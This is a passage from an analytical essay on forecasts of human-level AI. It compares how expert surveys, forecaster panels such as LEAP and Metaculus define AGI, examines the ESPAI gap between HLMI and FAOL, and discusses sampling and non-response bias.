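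GCRI states that assessing progress towards AGI is beyond the scope of its survey. Its entry for OpenAI, for example, does not mention GPT-3, though it lists OpenAI's funding, partners, goals and safety work. GPT-3 could attempt many different language tasks after seeing a few examples, and OpenAI opened access to it in June 2020, as the survey team began its main data collection. This was probably among the most important developments of the year for anyone trying to estimate when AGI would arrive.

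More projects could bring AGI sooner in principle, because each is another chance of success. If $n$ projects work independently and each has a probability $p$ of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of 72 projects has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 77%. If only two of the 72 have a 2% chance and the others have none, it is 4%. Nearly all the information about timing therefore comes from the individual chances, not the count, and the survey does not estimate those chances. Projects also aren't independent. Several that use the same method may all fail for the same reason, so adding another of the same kind raises the overall chance very little.

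Fewer projects can mean faster progress. When Google merged its two laboratories, a broad count of AI groups would have fallen by one, but the new laboratory could assign more researchers and computers to a single system. A field of five well-funded developers may be closer to AGI than a field of 72 in which most have only a few staff.

A few entries include dates given by the projects themselves. Pei Wang, who leads NARS, suggested in 2011 that it might reach human-level AI by 2021. ORBAI aimed for AGI by 2025, and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, aimed for around 2030. Astrum, founded in 2019, aimed for AGI within a decade, but its founder had taken another job by the time of the survey. The first two dates have passed, and neither project has built a system widely accepted as AGI. These dates are opinions from people with a stake in the answer, and being included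 in a project survey doesn't make them more reliable.

A record of what each project's systems can do, and how quickly they are improving, would be better evidence of when human-level AI will arrive than another count of projects. GCRI recommends research on projects' capabilities for this reason.

The survey also discusses whether work on AGI can earn money before anyone achieves AGI. If it can, companies have a reason to keep investing even if AGI is distant. GCRI found only hints of this in 2020. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now sell access to general-purpose models on a very large scale, which helps them pay for the next ones. That could bring AGI closer even if the number of projects were falling.

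## What survey questions mean by human-level AI

The dates in opinion surveys don't all refer to the same event, even when the surveys use the same term. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The ESPAI researchers have also used the term since 2016, but for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

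### How the questions define the event

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a ...". They wanted a new term because familiar ones, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom conceded that it might have been better to explain "most", which could refer to the number of professions or to the number of people working in them. If 20 of an economy's 100 professions employed 70% of its workers, a machine that could do only those 20 could do most workers' jobs but not most professions.

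"A typical human" is also an odd standard for skilled work. A typical human can't perform surgery, so even a machine that did it badly would meet the standard. Respondents probably had a typical surgeon in mind, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues started from this definition when they wrote the first ESPAI questionnaire, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and deliberately made it more demanding. Their HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A program that did all of a lawyer's work perfectly, but cost more to run than the lawyer's salary, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition for that profession but not ESPAI's. Other things being equal, the weaker definitions in earlier surveys should therefore have produced earlier dates.

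ESPAI also has a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and at lower cost than human workers. The 2023 instructions for both questions were to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

These definitions include no test for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, needs such tests to score its forecasters. It has two widely quoted questions, one on "weakly general" AI and one on the first "general" AI system, and each requires a single system to pass four tests.

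For weakly general AI, the system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which it convinces judges in a typed conversation that it is human;
- answer 90% of a set of questions that turn on ambiguous pronouns;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn to explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

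For general AI, the system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges actively try to expose it;
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot body;
- answer questions in many academic subjects, with at least 75% correct in each and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

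It is much easier to check whether a system passes these tests than whether machines can do "every task". But a system could pass all of them and still be unable to do most jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead asks its members to forecast whether and when most of the panel will vote that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Votes are easy to count, but members have to forecast their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology, and the panel could agree too early or too late.

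| Question | Event | Standard, including any cost condition | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Machines can do most professions | As well as a typical human | No test |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Machines can do every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | No test |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Machines could do every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers | No test |
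| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | AI can do 99% of the tasks people do for pay | As well as a typical human; no cost condition | No list of tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task; no cost condition | No list of tasks |
| LEAP | AGI exists | Better than the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Agreement of most panel members |
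| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | Set by the tests | Published criteria |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests, one of them physical | Set by the tests | Published criteria |

### Putting a percentage on "most"

Gruetzemacher and colleagues replaced words like "most" and "every" with percentages. They asked about 50%, 90% (described earlier) and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay. They counted tasks rather than jobs because a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly selected attendees at two large conferences in Stockholm and one on human-level AI in Prague. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the questionnaire.

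| Share of paid tasks | Kind of AI | Median years to a 10% chance | To a 50% chance | To a 90% chance | Respondents implying "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 5 |
| 90% | Many narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 8 |
| 99% | Many narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 15 |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 15 |

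The same people answered all five questions, so the differences in their answers come from the questions. For narrow systems, raising the threshold from 50% to 99% moved the median date from 2028 to 2068. The step from 90% to 99% accounted for 25 of those 40 years. Any report of a date for AI that can do "almost everything" should therefore state the threshold used.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because there is no agreed list of human tasks. "Writing software" could be one task or fifty. Respondents also estimated the share of tasks AI could do, with medians of 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered the whole possible range, and the investigators saw little value in them for quantitative forecasting. Disagreements about the present share must have come from different ideas of what counts as a task or of what AI could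 do in 2018, since that estimate didn't depend on expectations about future progress.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar threshold a year later, asking when machines will collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. They invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 responded. A technical error left some questions out of some of the questionnaires sent in autumn 2019, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. The main forecast combines 289 people's answers and gives a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by 2060.

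The closest question in the 2018 survey, about many narrow systems doing 90% of paid tasks, has a median of 2043. Part of the 17-year difference may come from the standard of performance, since it is harder to beat the median professional translator than to match a typical human at translation. The surveys also framed their questions differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked everyone for the years by which the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening (the *fixed-probabilities framing*). Zhang and colleagues asked some of their respondents for the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years framing*), which tends to produce later dates. The respondents were also different people, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to the definition.

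A comparison with ESPAI is just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with their own method and got 2058 for "every task". Their own survey gave 2060 for "over 90% of tasks", although that is the easier event and would be expected first. Opinion may have shifted towards later dates between the two surveys, which would hide the effect of the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues also put the old "every task" question to 49 people who had answered it in 2016, and the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. This is consistent with such a shift, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

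### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The most puzzling effect of wording is within ESPAI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116. The gap was wider in the two earlier waves, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

This looks like a contradiction. An occupation is either a large task or a collection of smaller ones, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. At any date $t$, it should be true that

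$$P(\text{HLMI by } t)\le P(\text{FAOL by } t),$$

which means that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If anything, the definition of FAOL is slightly easier to satisfy, because it only requires that the machines "could be built".

Differences between the people who answered the HLMI question and those who answered the FAOL question can't explain the gap. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, divided each group between the two framings, and assigned most questions at random. The HLMI forecast combines 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast 774, so chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to produce a gap of 69 years.

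The disagreement is smaller at the early end, with a 10% chance by 2027 for HLMI and by 2037 for FAOL. A straight line between the published points for FAOL gives it about a 15% chance by 2047, when HLMI has 50%. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because curves like these usually rise faster early on. The FAOL curve then rises slowly and takes decades to reach 50%, which makes the gap in years look especially large.

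Respondents may think of a task as short and well defined, like translating a page, and of an occupation as also involving planning, dealing with people and taking responsibility. The 2016 results fit this explanation. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, but their median estimates for automating the single job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America.

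But this can't be the whole explanation, because some single tasks also have later forecast dates than "every task". In the 2023 forecasts, solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics has a later 50% date than HLMI. Many respondents seem to have imagined ordinary tasks when they read "every task", without checking their answer against the hardest ones.

Another ESPAI question supports this reading. The investigators asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, then extrapolated that rate of progress. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues caution that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before AI as a whole does. Still, the HLMI date looks more like a forecast for a typical area than for the last one.

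People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. So they had already thought about a hard case and dated it when they reached the question about all occupations.

The HLMI group did not go through this exercise. FAOL respondents were also fairly consistent with themselves, since their answers for FAOL and for the last occupation moved closely together. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, a trimmed average of the 50% dates (one that leaves out extreme answers) moved about 38 years closer for FAOL between 2022 and 2023 and 32 for the last occupation, but only 12 for HLMI.

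The exercise could also have introduced a bias. The most common category for the last occupation was "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Many respondents apparently expected jobs like their own to survive longest, either because they know how hard those jobs are or because people struggle to imagine being replaced.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people in the FAOL group could allow for wars or economic collapse. This could contribute to the gap, but it would take a lot of disruption to explain all of it. Even if the chance of FAOL by 2047 were 25%, disruption would have to prevent half of the cases in which machines would otherwise have reached that level by then.

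Respondents were told to estimate when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. Some may still have allowed time for companies to buy the machines and for governments to permit them, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

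The dates for individual jobs suggest that slow adoption was not the main cause, because their order follows how hard respondents thought each job was for machines. Laws and public trust could easily delay self-driving trucks and robot surgeons, but respondents in 2016 expected truck drivers to be automated within 10 to 13 years and surgeons within 31 to 46, depending on where the respondents had studied. They expected AI researchers to be automated much later, although AI companies could start using an automated researcher almost at once.

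**Incoherent beliefs.** The survey shows that similar groups give incompatible answers when the question changes, but not that any individual holds contradictory beliefs, since each person gave a date for only one of the two events. Groups could easily differ in this way if most people have no settled view and work out an answer on the spot. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive.

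Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The most likely explanation is that the earlier questions made the FAOL group think about the hardest work, while the HLMI group read "every task" too loosely. An experiment could test this by asking some people the HLMI question after the list of occupations and others the FAOL question without it. If the explanation is right, the two groups' dates should be closer together.

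It would also mean that 2047 is too early a forecast for when AI could do literally every task. But 2116 is not necessarily a better forecast, since the respondents who gave it may have overestimated how long their own jobs would last.

### Trying the definitions on one system

Suppose a company builds a system that beats specialists at mathematics and programming and is good at most short office tasks. It can't do physical work, and it can't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. Whether this counts as human-level AI depends on the survey.

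The system fails both ESPAI definitions because it can't repair a sink. It also falls short of the 99% threshold for paid tasks, since physical work makes up far more than 1% of them on any sensible count. It almost certainly falls short of the 90% threshold used in two surveys. It might well be able to do 50% of paid tasks, the lowest threshold in the 2018 survey.

Müller and Bostrom's definition is harder to apply. The system would need to carry out most professions from start to finish, including those in which people spend months getting to know clients and colleagues. It would probably fail, but someone who counts mostly office professions and sets a low bar for typical human performance could argue that it passes.

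Under LEAP's definition, the lack of a body mostly does not count against the system. Its inability to learn over months is a more serious problem, because the best lawyers and managers rely on knowledge they build up slowly. The system should fail to meet the definition, though the official answer would depend on the panel's vote.

The system could qualify as weakly general AI on Metaculus if it passed the Turing test and mastered the video game, since none of the four tests requires a body or months of learning. It would fail the harder Metaculus question because it couldn't build the model car. If engineers connected it to a sufficiently skilful robot, it could pass that question too, but it would still be unable to learn a job.

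One system could therefore meet the criteria of one Metaculus question without meeting ESPAI's criteria for human-level AI. Listing the two dates as rival predictions of "AGI" would make this difference in definitions look like a disagreement about the speed of progress.

### What varied wording does to a single date

These differences are arguably useful, because Grace and colleagues vary their questions on purpose to measure how much the wording matters. If they had asked only about HLMI, readers would have seen 2047 with a fairly narrow confidence interval. That interval is narrow because the sample was large, and it shows only how precisely the survey measured average opinion. Answers to the FAOL question show a much larger uncertainty that the interval leaves out.

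Researchers can also use different wordings to check whether a change in opinion is real. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Sarma and colleagues reasonably argue that the direction of such shifts is more trustworthy than the dates. They also point out that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, since people with the same definition and information still reach very different conclusions.

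This is a good reason to ask several questions, but it makes any single date from the answers less useful. Someone aged 25 at the time of the 2023 survey would be 49 in 2047 and 118 in 2116, so the choice of question determines whether machines are forecast to replace all human work during that person's career. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2047" omits the definition and the much later date that similar experts gave for nearly the same event.

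Quoting "2047 to 2116" as a range would not solve the problem, because both years are medians. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20 years before that range begins.

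## Who is asked: researchers, forecasters and open crowds

Readers of a survey need to know who answered it and what their expertise was, because different groups give different dates even when they answer the same question. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked three groups when machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among robotics experts, 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among readers of a news website.

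### Knowledge of AI, work on AGI and skill at forecasting

Most opinion surveys go to people who publish AI research. These researchers know what current systems can do and have watched their own area progress, but most work on narrow problems. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect progress.

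A much smaller group works on AGI itself. They have probably thought longest about when it will arrive, but few people would spend a career on something they expected to take centuries. If they give early dates, that could be because they know more or because mostly optimists join the field.

Superforecasters qualify by their forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament organised by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Superforecasters as a group stayed accurate over several years, so luck is unlikely to explain their results. But the tournament was about geopolitics, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting a technology that could be decades away.

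*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers five kinds of forecaster. It concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses", and that none of their forecasts seem especially reliable.

### Two conferences

The 2009 conference survey polled people interested enough in AGI to attend a meeting about it. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel collected 21 paper forms, and the response rate is unknown. Müller and Bostrom report three of the results, in which respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass a Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The forms were not anonymous, and one of the people collecting them, Ben Goertzel, is a prominent advocate of AGI who leads two of the projects in GCRI's survey.

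Three years earlier, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College had polled a very different audience. The conference marked fifty years since the workshop that founded the field, and the audience included that workshop's surviving participants, many other prominent AI researchers and a group of graduate students. They voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never" and 23 (19%) expected it within 50 years.

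Some of the difference must come from the wording, since "every aspect of human intelligence" is a very demanding standard. But most of the Dartmouth audience expected machines to meet it after 2056 or never, while the typical AGI enthusiast expected Nobel-quality research by 2045. With a gap that wide, the two groups would probably have disagreed even if they had answered the same question.

### One definition, seven groups

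To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on AGI and its risks and one on the philosophy and theory of AI. The third group was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living AI authors.

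Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 responses came from the list of most-cited authors. The largest group, 72 responses, came from the AGI conference, where people might be predisposed to expect human-level AI early and were the keenest to reply. In early 2017 he therefore put the same question, with the same definition, to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. For comparison, 548 readers of The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, followed a link to the same questionnaire.

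| Survey and group | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conference | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
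| Müller and Bostrom: all | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh: AI experts | 200 | Not given | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh: robotics experts | 101 | Not given | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh: readers of The Conversation | 548 | Not given | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh was right about the AGI group, but its effect on the overall median is modest. The group's median for a 50% chance is 2040, eight to ten years earlier than those of the other three groups, while its median for a 10% chance is about the same as theirs. Because the group supplied 42% of the responses, the overall median for a 50% chance is also 2040. A simple average of the four groups' medians is 2047.

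That leaves a gap that AGI enthusiasts can't explain. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050, and Walsh's AI experts gave 2061. One possible reason is chance, since only 29 of the most-cited authors replied. Another is the form. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, but Walsh offered six years between 2025 and 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by interpolation. His respondents had also just judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have reminded them how varied human work is. (The options also make his two latest dates doubtful. A median of 2109 or 2118 depends on what one assumes "after 2100" to mean, and Walsh doesn't state his assumption.)

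Walsh observes that Müller and Bostrom's respondents resembled his non-experts more than his experts. That is true of the 50% dates (2040 for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2039 for Walsh's non-experts), but his non-experts were an unusual group. They had chosen to fill in a questionnaire on the subject just after reading an article about a computer beating leading poker players and how many jobs machines might take. A random sample of the public might well have given later dates.

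Müller and Bostrom left out people who ticked "never", which made their published dates earlier. For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 responses were "never". Counting these as later than any year moves the median from the middle of the 142 dated answers to about their 60th percentile, which is after 2075. Müller and Bostrom also counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both, so fewer than 170 people may have replied.

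The groups disagreed much more about what would follow human-level AI than about when it would arrive. The AGI group gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of human-level AI, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. The average probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 24% in the AGI group and 8% among the most-cited authors. The make-up of the sample therefore matters more for these figures than for the dates.

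### The AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist who doubted Müller and Bostrom's sample, had already surveyed a more distinguished group. In March 2016 he wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 of them (41%) replied, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Walsh reports that Etzioni asked when we would achieve superintelligence and gave them four answers to choose from.

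| Answer | Share of the 80 fellows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The poll asked only about dates, so it can't support that claim. It also doesn't clearly contradict Müller and Bostrom's dates, because the answer "More than 25 years" covered everything from 2041 on. A fellow who expected superintelligence in the year 3000 would have ticked it, but so would a fellow who agreed with the most-cited authors that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2050.

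A quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's poll chose "never" for superintelligence. Only 4% of responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey were "never" for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but superintelligence is a harder target, and Etzioni's fellows had no way to express partial doubt.

### People who don't reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey have different opinions from the people who ignore it. Suppose 60% of those who reply expect human-level AI by 2050, but only 40% of those who don't reply would say the same. With a response rate of 15%, the true figure for everybody is

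$$0.15\times 60\% + 0.85\times 40\% = 43\%,$$

and the published figure is 17 points too high. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong number.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's form because he thought that asking the question was itself biased. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's dates would be too early. To test this, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random and sent them personal emails pressing them to answer, and three did. Two gave dates earlier than was typical for their group, and the third gave a date later than the group's median but earlier than its average. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about sceptics, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. The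 25 people who still did not answer are also the most likely to share Dreyfus's view.

ESPAI has a better-defined population than the earlier surveys. For the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had a paper at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 (21%) responded. In 2022, 738 people (17%) responded. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, found addresses for 20,066 authors and received responses from 2,778, or 15% of those with working addresses.

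The 2023 ESPAI survey tried several ways of reaching people with no strong interest in the subject. It first offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the survey offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It also sent reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still easily have guessed the subject, because the emails included some of the investigators' names and links to earlier ESPAI surveys, which had been in the news.

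To check for non-response bias, they took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and compared public information about them. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

An imbalance of this kind distorts the average date only if the trait is also related to people's forecasts, and most of these traits were not detectably related. The exception was region: people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of those who answered that question and whose region is known. If they had replied as often as others, their share would have been around 46%, which by a rough calculation would move the average date by less than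 a year, too little to matter.

The test therefore rules out a large bias from region, seniority, citations or gender, but not the more worrying bias from opinion itself. Two professors may match on every trait that the investigators compared, even though one finds AGI fascinating and the other deletes any email that mentions the future of AI.

Grace and colleagues report that few respondents in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10.3% had thought that much about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. So people devoted to the subject did not dominate the sample. But nobody knows the equivalent figures for non-respondents, and milder interest could still have skewed who responded. In 2016, 8% of respondents said they had thought about HLMI "a great deal" and another 31% said "a lot".

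### Thirty years or seventy-four

In the 2016 wave, forecasts differed most by the region where respondents had studied. Grace and colleagues combined the forecasts within each region and found a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and within 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Neither citations nor years in the field predicted respondents' forecasts.

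The investigators grouped people by where they had been undergraduates, and many in the Asian group were studying or working elsewhere by then. Both groups published at the same conferences, read the same papers and often worked in the same departments. Their forecasts for near events were also almost the same, at 10.2 and 10.6 years for machines that could replace truck drivers. The forecasts differed by 10 years for surgeons and by 64 years for all occupations. The two groups seem to have agreed about what AI would do soon but disagreed about how far that progress would go.

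Nobody has shown why the forecasts differ by region. The difference persisted in 2022 and 2023, but the 11-year figure for 2023 compares Asia with all other regions combined, so it doesn't show how far the gap with North America has narrowed. The two groups' dates for the same event were 44 years apart, so at least one group was badly wrong, though their backgrounds have no obvious connection with forecasting skill. The median for the whole sample also depends on how many people from each region happened to publish at those conferences.

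### A panel instead of a poll

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month for at least three years. The organisers can therefore see when individuals change their minds, whereas answers from a new sample each time may differ only because the people are different. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel with 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys.

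| Group | Number | How the institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors and top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry employees | 76 | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, including specialists in AI and technology |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar bodies |
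| Superforecasters | 60 | A company that keeps a list of them |
| Members of the public | About 1,400 | Diligent participants in the institute's earlier studies |

Existing panelists could recommend others. The institute also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 12 of them took part.

Answering LEAP takes experts much more work than answering ESPAI. A typical LEAP survey has only five or six questions, but the median expert spent 44 minutes on it and the median superforecaster spent 90. As a result, the response rate is low. Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's full lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rest of LEAP's 339 experts came through recommendations and other routes.

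Murphy and colleagues found that about 28% of respondents had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for these imbalances by *raking*, which gives more weight to under-represented people until the sample matches the invitation list on several traits at once. The correction barely changed the results. Like the ESPAI comparison, it can only account for recorded traits. Both projects also have trouble recruiting from industry, where people are closest to the most advanced systems.

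On most questions, LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar answers. Individual experts still disagreed widely, and their disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts. We can therefore infer little about an expert's forecast from their profession.

Murphy and colleagues also found that experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. In Walsh's survey, the experts were more cautious than the non-experts. The questions differed and the surveys were eight years apart, but the choice of non-experts probably matters too. LEAP weights its public sample to resemble the American population, while Walsh's volunteers came from an article about AI. Experts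 don't seem to be consistently more or less cautious than non-experts.

### LEAP's newest dates for AGI

In April and May 2026, 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public took part in LEAP's eighth survey, which included a question about AGI. These numbers are smaller than in the first three surveys, so the panel may also have lost its less interested members. Panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. Besides the performance standard given earlier, the definition limits the cost of AGI to five times that of the equivalent human labour.

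According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050", but that leaves out the condition. The 50% applies only within the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. If $G(t)$ is the conditional chance by year $t$, the unconditional chance is

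$$F(t)=0.8\times G(t).$$

| Year | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when $G(t)$ reaches $0.5/0.8=62.5\%$. This is halfway between the experts' 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057, which can be compared with dates from surveys that set no such condition. By the same calculation, superforecasters give AGI a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than the published year.

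Even 2057 is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't always give the median of the combined answers. For example, three experts might put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of agreement by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 50% and 90%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 28.5%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 28.5%. The error is large here because the expert who most doubts that AGI will come also expects it soonest if it does. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

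Asking people to forecast a vote has caused confusion before. In the first survey, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of progress by 2030 as the best match. The average answer for the "rapid" description was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. Readers pointed this out, and the institute revised its report, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because respondents give the probability that most panelists will agree.

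The gap between experts and superforecasters is now only three years, but it used to be larger. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance and experts 45.5%. The experts' figure is shaky because no more than 15 of them answered, and only five of those specialised in the subject. The superforecasters' figure comes from about 30 people. In 2026, superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. That question used a different definition of AGI and a different judge, but the change is large enough that superforecasters as a group have probably moved towards earlier dates.

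### Volunteers

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median year for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by January 2025. Metaculus's list of questions for 26 July 2026 shows a median of October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median date was about six years away in both January 2025 and July 2026. For the easier question on "weakly general" AI, the median was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters.

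These crowds are larger than any LEAP group, and their members can revise a forecast on the day of a new development. But nobody invites them from a list, so there is no response rate and there are no non-respondents to compare with participants. People who answer a question about AGI on a forecasting site are likely to find AGI interesting and plausible. They range from beginners to forecasters with excellent records.

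### What people gain from their answers

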